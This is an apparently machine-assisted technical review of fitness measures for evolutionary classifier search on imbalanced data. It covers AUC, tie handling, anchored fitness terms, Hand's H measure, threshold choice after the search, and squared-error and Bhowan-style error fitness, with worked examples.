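The choice of fitness also matters when a search selects the training data. *A binary PSO based ensemble under-sampling model for rebalancing imbalanced training data* (2025) uses a particle swarm, in which candidates move towards the best positions found so far, to decide which cases from the common class to keep. It warns that accuracy would misguide the search, since a classifier can score well while neglecting the rare class.

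Outside evolutionary search, the case for resampling has weakened. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a study of logistic regression in which resampling did not raise AUC and improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity only as much as moving the decision threshold did. Resampling also made the predicted probabilities of the rare class far too high. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-evaluated published clinical prediction tasks, recommends against routine rebalancing when doctors need reliable probabilities.

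The damage varies with the method. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured calibration error, the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, for two kinds of tree ensemble. SMOTE raised it by only 0.009. On a data set with 70 common cases for each rare one, random undersampling raised it from 0.008 to 0.395. A single recalibration step removed the damage in Liu's tests, but *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations in which recalibration sometimes failed.

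These studies trained conventional learners and could adjust the threshold afterwards. An evolutionary search that computes accuracy at a fixed threshold may already have discarded the candidates worth adjusting. With a higher threshold, C might catch the same 40 positives with only 20 false alarms. At its present threshold, its accuracy is 0.895, lower than that of the all-negative classifier, so the search discards it before anyone can raise the threshold. To avoid this without resampling, the program would have to find each candidate's best threshold before computing its fitness.

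Full rebalancing also sets a cost ratio, which may not match the user's. In the 1,000-case example, it makes one miss count as much as 19 false alarms because there are 19 negatives for each positive. Lombardo and colleagues show that accuracy on rebalanced data agrees with total cost only when the cost ratio equals this ratio of class sizes. A classifier that catches 45 positives and raises 150 false alarms has a higher balanced accuracy than C, 0.87 against 0.85, but C has a lower total cost whenever a miss costs less than 11 false alarms. A designer who knows that a miss costs as much as k false alarms can instead put k copies of each positive into the training set, and accuracy will then rank candidates by their total cost.

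No resampling scheme helps if the fitness measures performance on only one class. A classifier that labels every case positive has a true positive rate of 1 on any sample that contains a positive case, balanced or not.

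## Area under the ROC curve as fitness

A classifier that gives every case the same output has an AUC of 0.5. A search that maximises AUC therefore discards constant rules once it finds a classifier that ranks cases better than chance, whereas a search that maximises TPR gives the top score to a rule that labels every case positive. But AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, not on which side of the decision threshold they fall, so a search can reach a high AUC and still return a classifier that labels every case positive.

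### The curve and the count of pairs

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Suppose a classifier gives three positive cases the outputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and four negative cases 0.75, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.52. With a threshold above 0.9, it labels nothing positive, so both rates are 0. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up by 1/3 at each positive case and right by 1/4 at each negative one.

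| Threshold just below | Case passed | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | positive | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | negative | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | positive | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | negative | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.55 | negative | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.52 | negative | 1 | 1 |

Each negative case adds a column of width 1/4 to the area under the curve. The column's height is the share of positives with a higher output than that negative. The heights are 2/3, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 11/12, or about 0.92.

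Counting pairs of one positive and one negative gives the same area. Three positives and four negatives make 12 pairs, and the classifier puts 11 of them in the right order, all except the positive at 0.7 and the negative at 0.75. Statisticians call this count the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, and AUC is the count divided by the number of pairs. If a positive and a negative have the same output, the curve moves diagonally past both and the pair counts half. A constant classifier has only ties, so its curve is a straight diagonal with an area of 0.5 under it.

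This makes AUC a much better guide for a search than TPR. The example with 50 positives and 950 negatives has 47,500 pairs, so ordering one more pair correctly raises the fitness slightly. If the whole population consisted of constant rules, any candidate that ordered slightly more than half the pairs correctly would beat all of them. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) points out that candidates with an AUC below 0.5 can be useful too, because reversing their predictions lifts them above 0.5. In genetic programming, a mutation that changes the sign of a tree's output does this in one step.

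### Good rankings with useless labels

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the table labels all seven cases positive. Its TPR is 1 and its TNR is 0, despite an AUC of 0.92. At a threshold of 0.65, it would still label every positive correctly and mislabel only one negative.

Adding the same number to every output, or applying any other strictly increasing transformation, preserves their order and so leaves the AUC unchanged. With a fixed decision threshold, shifting the outputs of even a perfect ranker can therefore make it label everything positive or everything negative while its AUC stays at 1. Selection on AUC cannot distinguish between these versions, so where the outputs fall relative to the threshold depends on the initial population, chance, and the biases of crossover and mutation.

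In the credit-scoring set-up of Cao and colleagues, for example, a tree that only adds two informative attributes labels every customer positive but might still rank them well. Subtracting a suitable constant from its output would fix the labels without raising the AUC, so selection would not favour the corrected tree.

Reps, Aickelin and Garibaldi (2014) ran a search with this kind of freedom in *Tuning a Multiple Classifier System for Side Effect Discovery using Genetic Algorithms*. They wanted to find out which medical events after a prescription are side effects of the drug. Five conventional classifiers each gave a drug-event pair a confidence between 0 and 1, and a genetic algorithm evolved the weights used to add these confidences together. The data held 5,710 labelled drug-event pairs for 25 drugs, a fifth of them reserved for validation. The population had 1,000 candidates, and the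 search stopped after 500 iterations.

The fitness was a partial AUC, which covers only the part of the curve where specificity is at least 0.9. The best weights were 0.701, 0.314, 0.002, 0.026 and 0.012, and the system labelled a drug-event pair a side effect if the weighted sum reached 0.4381. Multiplying all five weights by 0.4 would not change the order of any two sums, so the fitness would stay the same. But the largest possible sum would drop from 1.055 to 0.422, which is below the threshold, so the system would label every pair negative.

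Reps and colleagues avoided this problem by setting a threshold that suited the evolved weights. On the validation data, the system had a sensitivity of 0.430 and a specificity of 0.987, an imbalance that is expected when fitness is restricted to high specificity. Of the side effects it flagged, 78% were real. The search added little, since the system's partial AUC of 0.772 was not significantly higher than the 0.769 of its best single classifier.

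One of the five component classifiers, a logistic regression, ranked drug-event pairs about as well as the nearest-neighbour classifier but labelled them badly. Reps and colleagues had tuned it for the same partial AUC, though with a grid search. Its partial AUC was 0.693, against 0.695 for the nearest-neighbour classifier, and did not reveal the problem with the labels. Its sensitivity was 0.861 and its specificity 0.003, which means it called about 98% of the pairs side effects. The two labels were probably mixed up, because swapping them gives a sensitivity of 0.139 and a specificity of 0.997, much closer to the other classifiers.

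There seems to be no published evolutionary run in which using AUC as fitness demonstrably produced a one-label classifier. The evidence for the risk is the derivation and non-evolutionary examples, such as this logistic regression and the image detector LASTED, which had a recall of 12% despite an AUC of 0.81. The frequency of the problem in practice is unknown. A designer who checks the labels would probably notice it and fix it in a few minutes by moving the threshold, so such cases are unlikely to be published.

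### AUC computed from labels

Some studies calculate "AUC" from the final labels, without using the outputs behind them. With only two possible outputs, the ROC curve has a single point between its two corners, and the area below it is

(1 + TPR − FPR) / 2 = (TPR + TNR) / 2

which is balanced accuracy. A program can compute this by accident if it passes labels to a routine that expects numerical outputs.

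*Anchor-based oversampling for imbalanced tabular data via contrastive and adversarial learning* (Mohammadi, Nazerfard and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) defines AUC as the mean of recall and specificity. It uses AUC to evaluate a method for generating artificial rare cases, not as a fitness function. Without any added cases, the paper's support vector machines score exactly 0.5000 on five of the 16 data sets, averaged over five random splits. They almost certainly gave every test case in those data sets the common label. Their outputs may still have ranked the cases well, so that changing the threshold would have given useful labels, but an AUC computed from labels doesn't measure that ranking.

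As fitness, this measure has the opposite weakness from true AUC. At a threshold of 0.5, the seven-case classifier with an AUC of 0.92 would score (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as a constant rule, so selection could easily discard a classifier that ranks cases very well. However, the search is unlikely to end with a one-label classifier, just as when the same measure is called balanced accuracy.

If balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold is labelled AUC, a designer may expect to be able to adjust the threshold after the search. But the search never rewarded ranking cases well on either side of that threshold, so moving it may gain little.

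### How ties count

The value of 0.5 for a constant classifier depends on counting ties as halves. A program that compares outputs with "greater than" counts ties as losses, and one that uses "greater than or equal to" counts them as wins. For classifier C, which has a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90, the choice matters a great deal if only its labels are available:

| Classifier | Ties as losses | Ties as halves | Ties as wins |
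|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| C, labels only | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Perfect ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If ties count as wins, a constant classifier scores as high as a perfect one and higher than C. This brings back the TPR plateau and is worse in one respect, because rounding a classifier's outputs can never lower the score and can raise it by turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which count as correct. A search could therefore raise its fitness from almost any starting point by making the outputs coarser until they were all equal.

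Counting ties as losses prevents classifiers with constant outputs from scoring well, but it undervalues those with few distinct outputs, such as small decision trees. Rounding can also create accidental ties. Many programs pass the raw output through an S-shaped function with a fixed range, and in standard double-precision arithmetic such a function typically returns exactly its maximum for all raw outputs above about 37. A classifier that gives a positive case 50 and a negative case 40 has ranked them correctly, but the function's outputs are tied.

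### A fitness that also counts correct labels

The best evidence in favour of an AUC-like fitness comes from Doucette and Heywood (2008), in *GP Classification under Imbalanced Data sets*. They argued that AUC discourages degenerate classifiers because it rewards high recall and a low false positive rate together, at many thresholds. They also saw that ranking alone would not put the outputs on the correct side of the threshold, so they added a second term:

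fitness = TP × TN + number of correctly ordered pairs

The product TP × TN is the number of positive-negative pairs in which both cases are labelled correctly. In their system, an S-shaped function maps each tree's output to a value between −1 and 1, and the threshold is zero. A correctly labelled pair is therefore also in the right order, with its positive case above zero and its negative case below. It earns two points, while a pair that is only in the right order earns one. The count of correctly ordered pairs uses "greater than", so ties add nothing to it.

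For the seven-case classifier at a threshold of 0.5, TP is 3 and TN is 0, so its fitness is 0 + 11 = 11. Subtracting 0.15 from every output keeps the order the same but moves three of the four negatives below the threshold, which raises the fitness to 3 × 3 + 11 = 20, out of a possible 24. AUC is the same for both versions, but the extra term anchors the threshold by making selection strongly favour the version with useful labels. Adding a squared-error term to AUC would also anchor it, by tying the outputs to fixed target values.

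A classifier that gives every case the same label scores zero on the product, so it can reach at most half the maximum. With 47,500 pairs, it would score 47,500 if it ranked every pair correctly. Classifier C labels both cases correctly in 40 × 855 = 34,200 pairs, and each of these pairs adds two points, so it scores at least 68,400.

A weaker anchor would count a pair only if it is in the right order and its positive case scores above zero. This would penalise the all-negative classifier but not a good ranker that labels everything positive.

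Doucette and Heywood expected evolution to find good rankings first and then centre them on zero. The formula does not require this order, because one change can earn both points for a pair, but the fitness works either way.

They tested it on six public data sets, with 345 to 48,842 cases. The rare class made up 8.7% of the most unbalanced set (abalone) and 42% of the least unbalanced (liver disorders). Each run evolved 800 trees for 50 generations, and a quarter of each data set was kept for testing. In every generation the program drew a new sample with equal numbers from both classes. The comparison runs sampled the same way but used the number of correct labels as fitness. They ran each fitness function 50 times on each data set.

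The new fitness gave significantly higher AUC on the test cases for all six data sets, at the 99% confidence level on five and at 95% on the liver data. Results also varied much less from run to run, so a user who can do only a few runs is less likely to get a poor one. The gain on the liver data suggests that the benefit isn't limited to strongly unbalanced problems.

Balanced sampling does not seem to explain the gain. In a separate test, Doucette and Heywood kept the count of correct labels as fitness and compared balanced samples with the full training data. They found no significant difference in AUC. (Balancing may still have improved the labels at the fixed threshold, which AUC would not show.)

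The results against conventional methods were more mixed. At least 60% of the evolved classifiers beat naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, on four of the six data sets, but none did on the other two. At least half beat the decision-tree learner C4.5 on four data sets, and at least a quarter did on another. The method did worst on the largest data set, Adult, where 50 generations of sampling covered only 7% of the training cases. Doucette and Heywood suggest that longer runs might help there.

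The study has no runs with the pair count alone, so it doesn't show how much each term contributed. It also reports only AUC, without TPR or TNR at the threshold of zero, so readers can't tell how many classifiers in either group were lopsided.

The method of measuring AUC may also have favoured the new fitness somewhat. The program estimated the ROC curve from 22 evenly spaced thresholds between −1 and 1, about 0.095 apart. Raw outputs of 5 and 10 become 0.987 and 0.9999, which fall between the same two thresholds, so their order has no effect on the estimate. A tree that ranked well but had all its outputs close to 1 would therefore get a poor AUC, and the anchoring term discourages such trees. Still, the new fitness had an advantage on all six data sets, over 50 runs each, which is solid evidence that it is better than counting correct labels.

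### Hand's objection and the replies

AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no user would choose. Suppose classifier D ranks 30 of the 50 positives above every negative and orders the remaining cases at random. Its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, lower than the 0.85 that C gets from its labels. If D flags only those 30 cases, it has 20 misses and no false alarms, while C has 10 misses and 95 false alarms. If one miss is as bad as *r* false alarms, D's errors are equivalent to 20*r* false alarms and C's to 10*r* + 95. D is therefore better whenever *r* is below 9.5, but selection on AUC would favour C.

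When two ROC curves cross, the classifier with the higher AUC can be worse at the thresholds that matter. Hand argues that crossing is likely when a designer improves a classifier in small steps, since similar classifiers have similar curves. An evolutionary search compares similar classifiers in every generation. In a 1998 study that Hand cites, only one of ten data sets had a classifier that was best at every threshold. A partial AUC like the one Reps and colleagues used reduces the problem by leaving out the irrelevant part of the curve.

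Hand's main objection is that AUC assumes different error costs for different classifiers when it is used to measure how well each will perform once somebody picks a good threshold.

Suppose that a share *q* of the cases with a given output are positive, that *q* rises with the output, and that missing a positive is *r* times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, labelling such a case positive has an expected loss of 1 − *q*, and labelling it negative has an expected loss of *q* × *r*. The best threshold is the output at which the two are equal, which gives *r* = (1 − *q*) / *q*. Every possible threshold is therefore best for a particular value of *r*.

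Now average the classifier's cost over many thresholds, each time using the cost ratio for which that threshold is best. To choose the thresholds, draw cases at random and use their outputs. If the two costs always add up to 1, the average works out as

average cost = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC)

So maximising AUC is the same as minimising this average cost. But the classifier's own outputs determine which cost ratios enter the average, and how often.

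Suppose that half the cases in a data set are positive. Classifier A is unsure about every case, and its *q* is always between 0.4 and 0.6. The cost ratios in its average run from 1.5 to 0.67, so the two errors cost about the same. Classifier B is more confident, with *q* equal to 0.1 for half the cases and 0.9 for the rest. In its average, a miss costs either nine times as much as a false alarm or one ninth as much. But a missed tumour does the same harm whichever classifier missed it. Hand compares using AUC to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height.

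Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses one distribution of cost ratios for all classifiers. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) recommends reporting it twice, once with a distribution based on the researcher's beliefs about the costs and once with a standard distribution. The original standard distribution treated the two types of error symmetrically, and the 2012 paper replaced it with an asymmetric one for unbalanced data. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) describe the measure as widely adopted.

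Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) gave the main reply in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept the mathematics but reject the assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Users may not know how to choose it, and the best threshold for one set of cases may not be the best for the next.

Flach and colleagues therefore draw the threshold and the costs independently. The threshold is again the output of a random case, but all cost proportions are now equally likely, whatever the classifier. With the two classes weighted equally, the expected loss is

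expected loss = (1 − AUC) / 2 + 1/4

which falls in a straight line as AUC rises and involves the same costs for every classifier. AUC is then a coherent measure of classification performance. They add that nobody disputes its coherence as a measure of ranking. For users who do choose optimal thresholds, they recommend the area under the cost curve, which plots the lowest attainable loss against the relative weight of the two errors, and they show that the H measure is a variant of it.

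The constant 1/4 is the expected loss from setting the threshold at random. Even a perfect ranker incurs it, because a threshold at the output of a random positive case misses half the positives on average, and one at the output of a random negative case flags half the negatives. The reply's defence of AUC therefore holds for a user who sets the threshold more or less blindly. A designer who intends to choose it carefully is closer to the situation Hand describes.

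*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls the H measure's distributional assumptions arbitrary and reports that defenders of AUC find them unnatural. A default distribution of costs is a guess, but the H measure applies the same guess to every candidate.

Hand's objection matters less for an evolutionary search than the threshold problem does. It means that selection may favour the wrong one of two fairly good rankers, as with C and D. It gives no reason to expect selection to produce a classifier that ignores its input, because both sides agree that higher AUC means better ranking.

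### Choosing the threshold after the search

If a search has produced a good ranker with badly placed outputs, the designer can choose a new threshold. *ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) mentions this as a common use of ROC curves. The designer runs the classifier on labelled cases that the search did not use, calculates the total cost at every possible threshold and picks the threshold with the lowest total. That threshold lies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the curve, whatever the cost ratio.

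For the seven-case example with a miss worth ten false alarms, the costs are:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Evolved trees rarely output probabilities, so the designer usually has to compare thresholds on real cases. If the outputs were reliable probabilities, the designer could instead use a threshold of 1 / (1 + *r*), or about 0.09 for a ratio of ten.

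With AUC as fitness, choosing the threshold after the search does not harm the search itself, since no candidate loses a tournament because of where its outputs lie on the scale. This can happen when fitness is accuracy at a fixed threshold.

Changing the threshold cannot help a classifier that gives every case the same output, since any threshold puts all the cases on the same side. The constant rules that a TPR search produces therefore cannot be repaired this way, while an all-positive classifier from an AUC search may need only a new threshold. A classifier that outputs only labels is almost as inflexible, because changing the threshold can only keep its current labels or make them all positive or all negative.

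Choosing a threshold also requires enough positive cases. A TPR of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06 when measured on 50 positives and about 0.13 on ten. With so few cases, a threshold may have the lowest measured cost largely by chance, so the final cost should be estimated on a third set of cases.

The best threshold also changes with prevalence. Suppose C is used where only 1% of cases are positive, with the same TPR and TNR. Among 1,000 cases it now misses 2 positives and raises 99 false alarms, while all-negative misses 10 positives. C is better only if a miss is more than about 12.4 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 2.375 times at a prevalence of 5%. AUC would be the same at both prevalences, so it can't show that the threshold needs to change.

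*Genetic Programming for Classification with Unbalanced Data* (Bhowan, 2021), a thesis completed in 2012, compared static and dynamic strategies for turning a tree's output into a class during evolution. On binary problems with unbalanced data, the choice made no significant difference to the evolved classifiers. That is plausible if the fitness rewards correct labels, because selection then moves the outputs to suit a fixed boundary. The finding may not hold for a fitness based only on ranking. *A Threshold-free Classification Mechanism in Genetic Programming for High-dimensional Unbalanced Classification* (Pei, Xue and colleagues, 2020) removed the threshold. On seven data sets, its method often classified better than genetic programming that dealt with the imbalance through the fitness function.

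A designer who knows the cost ratio can measure fitness more directly, as each candidate's cost at its own best threshold. This is fast if the program sorts each candidate's outputs once. Hand notes that if the cost of an error is inversely proportional to the size of the class, this method leads to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between TPR and FPR at any threshold. With the user's real costs, selection would correctly favour D over C whenever *r* is below 9.5. The program has to save the best threshold with the classifier, because the winner might still label every case positive at the default threshold.

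## Fitness based on the size of the errors

TPR, accuracy and balanced accuracy all count correct labels, so a positive case just below the decision threshold lowers them as much as one far below it. An error-based fitness measures how far each output is from a target, usually 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Candidates that assign identical labels can then differ in fitness, so selection can choose between them on many plateaus. The bias towards the common class remains unless the designer also changes how much each class contributes to the total error.

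The usual measure is the mean squared error:

mean squared error = average of (output − target)² over all cases

Suppose outputs run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A positive case with an output of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81. If a mutation raises the output to 0.4, the classifier still labels the case negative, so TPR and accuracy stay the same. However, the squared error drops to 0.36.

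Small steps like this can take a search past the local optimum in the earlier fraud example. There, selection on accuracy discarded a rule that flagged payments from new devices, because it caught 10 frauds but raised 15 false alarms. Suppose that every detector outputs 0.05 for every payment, and a mutation raises the output to 0.4 for the 25 payments from new devices. All the labels stay negative, but the squared error falls.

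| Detector | Output for suspicious payments | Output for the rest | Accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.0475 |
| New-device rule, labels as outputs | 1 | 0 | 0.945 | 0.0550 |
| New-device rule, milder outputs | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.0444 |
| Later rule (40 frauds, 20 false alarms) | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.970 | 0.0232 |

The milder rule scores better than the constant, so selection keeps it and later changes can build on it. Once the rule picks out 60 payments of which 40 are fraudulent, the best output for them is two thirds, so they get the positive label.

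The fitness measure has to include errors from both classes. Squared error on the positives alone would distinguish between classifiers with the same TPR, but minimising it would lead the search towards an output of 1 for every case.

Evolved trees also need a limit on their outputs. If the target for a positive case is 1, a raw output of 50 gives the correct label but a squared error of 49², or 2,401. An S-shaped function applied to the raw output avoids this. Doucette and Heywood chose such a function partly because it encourages outputs to move away from the class boundary. Rounding can still make extreme outputs identical, so constant rules with such outputs can form a plateau.

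### Squared error when positives are rare

In the example with 50 positives and 950 negatives, a classifier that outputs *c* for every case has a mean squared error of

0.05 × (1 − *c*)² + 0.95 × *c*²

The mean squared error of a constant output *c* is lowest, at 0.0475, when *c* equals the prevalence, 0.05. Classifier C makes 105 mistakes. If it outputs only 1 and 0, each mistake has a squared error of 1, so its mean squared error is 0.105. Selection therefore favours the constant, which labels every case negative at a threshold of 0.5.

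A classifier that labels every case correctly can still have a higher squared error than the constant classifier. If it outputs 0.51 for every positive and 0.49 for every negative, its squared error is 0.240, about five times the constant classifier's.

Both classifiers could beat the constant if their outputs were different. Of the 135 cases that C flags, 29.6% are positive, compared with about 1.2% of the other 865. If C output 0.296 for the first group and 0.012 for the second, its squared error would be 0.038. But 0.296 is below 0.5, so this version of C would also label every case negative.

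Squared error is lowest when each output equals the share of positives among the cases that receive it. If *q* is that share and *a* is the output, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *q*)*a*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*a* − *q*)². Only the second term depends on the output, and it is zero when *a* = *q*. If positives are rare and hard to recognise, *q* may stay below 0.5 for every case, and the classifier with the lowest squared error will then label every case negative at the default threshold.

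That classifier may still be useful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold for reliable probabilities is about 0.09. At that threshold, the version of C with softer outputs flags the same 135 cases as before. A designer whose squared-error search returns an all-negative classifier should check whether its outputs vary. If they do, lowering the threshold may be enough to fix the classifier.

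Doucette and Heywood group squared error with the count of correct labels because both weight all cases equally. They consider equal weighting natural when the classes are balanced and carry equal risk, but questionable for most real data.

### Averaging the errors of each class

The designer can remove the advantage of the common class by averaging the squared errors within each class first:

per-class error = (mean squared error on positives + mean squared error on negatives) / 2

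The best constant is now 0.5, with an error of 0.25. C mislabels 20% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, so with outputs of 1 and 0 its error averaged over the two classes is 0.15, which is lower than that of any constant.

| Classifier | Mean squared error | Per-class error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output of 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.453 |
| Constant output of 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| C with outputs of 1 and 0 | 0.105 | 0.150 |
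| C with outputs of 0.296 and 0.012 | **0.038** | 0.300 |
| C with outputs of 0.889 and 0.182 | 0.111 | **0.126** |
| Perfect labels, outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

For C, the best outputs by per-class error are 0.889 and 0.182. They lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so the default threshold gives C's labels. (The first figure is also the precision that C would have if half the cases were positive.)

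The last row shows that per-class error can still rank classifiers differently than the correctness of their labels would. The classifier with perfect labels beats every constant, but it loses to two versions of C because its outputs are so close to the threshold. Further mutations could easily fix this by spreading its outputs apart.

In this example, the per-class average makes one miss count as much as 19 false alarms, as full rebalancing of the training data does. If the designer knows that a miss should count as much as 10 false alarms, the program can multiply the squared errors of the positives by 10 and leave the others unchanged. The best outputs for C are then 0.81 and 0.10, and a threshold of 0.5 again gives C's labels. The weighted squared errors add up to about 166 for C and 328 for the best constant.

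### Bhowan's error terms

Bhowan's error-based fitness keeps the count of correct labels and adds a reward for small mistakes. Cao and colleagues, who tested it on credit data, attribute it to a 2010 paper by Bhowan, Zhang and Johnston. The formula is

fitness = TPR + TNR + (1 − E₁) + (1 − E₂)

where E₁ is the error of the rare class and E₂ that of the common class. To find a class's error, the program takes the outputs of the cases it mislabelled, ignores their signs and scales them to lie between 0 and 1. The error is the average of the largest and the smallest. Correctly labelled cases do not enter E₁ or E₂, so a confident correct output costs nothing, and a classifier without mistakes gets the maximum fitness of 4.

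The extra terms distinguish between candidates that have the same TPR and TNR. A candidate whose mistakes lie close to the threshold needs only a small change to correct them, so it is a better parent than one whose mistakes lie far from it.

Cao and colleagues object that one extreme output can dominate a class's error, so they tried replacing the average of the two extremes with the mean or the median of all the wrong outputs in the class. If a classifier misses five positives, with scaled errors of 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.90, Bhowan's formula gives an error of 0.46, the mean is 0.22 and the median is 0.05.

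All three versions can reward an extra mistake. Suppose a classifier misses one of 50 positives, with an error of 0.90. If a mutation makes it miss a second positive by 0.02, TPR falls by 0.02, but the class's average error drops from 0.90 to 0.46. Fitness therefore rises by 0.42 even though the classifier labels fewer cases correctly. Averaging over every case in the class, with correctly labelled cases counted as zero, would remove this incentive. The first miss would then contribute 0.018 to the error, and the second would add 0.0004.

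The formula may also give degenerate classifiers a high score, depending on how the program scales the outputs, which Cao and colleagues do not specify. Suppose a fixed function scales outputs near zero to errors near zero. An all-positive classifier whose outputs are all barely above zero then has a TPR of 1, a TNR of 0 and almost no error in either class, so its fitness is nearly 3. C would get only 2.7 if both its class errors were 0.5.

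Multiplying C's outputs by a small positive number would keep its labels and raise its fitness to nearly 3.7, so the search can find a fitter classifier than the all-positive one. The all-positive classifier could still win tournaments early in the run, before any useful classifier has small outputs.

### Tests on credit data and other benchmarks

Cao and colleagues tested the plain sum TPR + TNR and the three error-based functions on the German credit data and an Australian data set. Because the Australian data were nearly balanced, the researchers removed some of the bad risks, leaving about 92 bad risks and 191 good ones for testing.

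| Fitness | German TPR / TNR | German balanced accuracy | Australian TPR / TNR | Australian balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR + TNR | 0.757 / 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.803 / 0.915 | 0.859 |
| With Bhowan's error terms | 0.823 / 0.616 | 0.720 | 0.842 / 0.853 | 0.848 |
| With mean errors | 0.770 / 0.745 | 0.758 | 0.840 / 0.877 | 0.859 |
| With median errors | 0.743 / 0.751 | 0.747 | 0.803 / 0.914 | 0.859 |

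None of the error terms raised balanced accuracy on either data set. Bhowan's terms shifted accuracy from one class to the other. On the German data, classifiers evolved with them correctly identified about 10 more bad risks but rejected about 50 more good ones. This is an improvement only if accepting a bad risk costs more than five times as much as rejecting a good one.

Nobody chose that ratio, and the formula treats the two classes alike, so the shift must have come from the data or from the range of the trees' outputs. Using the mean error removed most of the shift on the German data, which fits the objection to extreme outputs.

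Cao and colleagues describe the gains from the mean version as significant, but on the German data it found only two more bad risks than the plain sum and rejected about five more good ones. Cao and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. On the Australian data, the mean version raised TPR and lowered TNR by nearly four points each, which helps only a lender that cares more about catching bad risks than accepting good ones.

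The credit data contained information that none of these searches used. On the German data, a support vector machine with class weights had a TPR of 0.773 and a TNR of 0.823, and a conventionally trained neural network had 0.760 and 0.886. The study does not show whether error sizes alone can prevent a degenerate classifier, because all four fitness functions include TPR + TNR.

Another fitness function from Bhowan's work, as Fitzgerald and Ryan describe it, measures how much of the variation in a tree's outputs comes from the difference between the two class averages. The square root of this share, called the correlation ratio, is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if the outputs are identical within each class but differ between the classes. The function adds 1 to the ratio if each class's average lies on the correct side of zero.

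That extra point discourages one-label classifiers but still allows classifiers that are nearly as one-sided. If 49 of 50 positives have an output of −0.1 and the last has an output of 10, their average is about 0.10, which is on the correct side even though 98% of the positives get the wrong label.

In Fitzgerald and Ryan's tests, this fitness function led to a lower AUC than balanced accuracy on two data sets, with 0.76 against 0.80 for liver disorders and 0.56 against 0.72 for E. coli. Its test accuracy on the E. coli data also varied more, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across the 50 runs, compared with 10 for balanced accuracy, so some runs must have performed very badly. But on the liver data its TPR and TNR were closer together, at 68% and 72%, compared with 57% and 88% for balanced accuracy.

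### Classifiers without graded outputs

Basing fitness on the size of the errors helps only if the outputs can take intermediate values. In *A comparison of machine learning techniques for survival prediction in breast cancer*, the trees combined 70 yes-or-no gene measurements using AND, OR and NOT, so every output was 0 or 1 and every mistake had the same size. Weighting false negatives by 0.9 and false positives by 0.1 changed the relative importance of the two errors, but the fitness still did not measure how close a wrong output was to being correct.

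The weights cut average misses from 9.82 to 4.32, but deaths and survivals were equally common, so this result provides little evidence about rare classes.

An older scoring method had fewer misses than the evolved trees. It compares a patient's gene activity with a typical profile for a good prognosis and applies a cut-off that its designers chose to keep misses low. It averaged 1.78 misses and 16.24 errors in total, for a weighted error of about 3.0, compared with 5.1 for the evolved trees. The comparison is rough because the scoring method was tested on a somewhat different set of patients and the evolutionary runs lasted only five generations. Still, it shows how much a graded score with a suitable threshold can achieve without a new search.

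Graded outputs could also help with the flower problem on which Valko and colleagues evolved spiking networks (presented at a conference in December 2005, though the paper is dated 2026 online). A network that always names the same species gets the same accuracy whichever species it names. If such networks had a graded output for each species, an error measure could distinguish between them, because a network whose output for the correct species is a close second would have a smaller error than one whose output for it is near zero.

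### Lower error does not always mean better ranking

Doucette and Heywood cite a 2003 proof by Yan and colleagues that minimising squared error or cross-entropy is not sufficient to maximise AUC. Cross-entropy is another measure of error size. For each case, it takes the output as the probability of a positive label and computes −ln of the probability given to the correct label, so it penalises confident mistakes very heavily.

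A small example with four positives and four negatives shows the conflict:

| Classifier | Outputs for positives | Outputs for negatives | Mean squared error | Cross-entropy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.240 | 0.673 | **1** |
| Confident | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | **0.089** | **0.293** | 0.94 |

The confident classifier ranks one of the 16 pairs wrongly, but most of its outputs are close to their targets. Selection on either error measure would favour it, while selection on AUC would favour the cautious classifier.

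The conflict disappears if the search gets close enough to the lowest possible error. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) proves this for a family of error measures that includes squared error and logistic loss, which is cross-entropy applied to the output of an S-shaped function. For these measures, the gap between a classifier's error and the lowest possible error limits how far its ranking can fall short of the best possible one. This is because the error is lowest when each output matches the true probability that the case is positive, and ordering cases by that probability gives the highest AUC.

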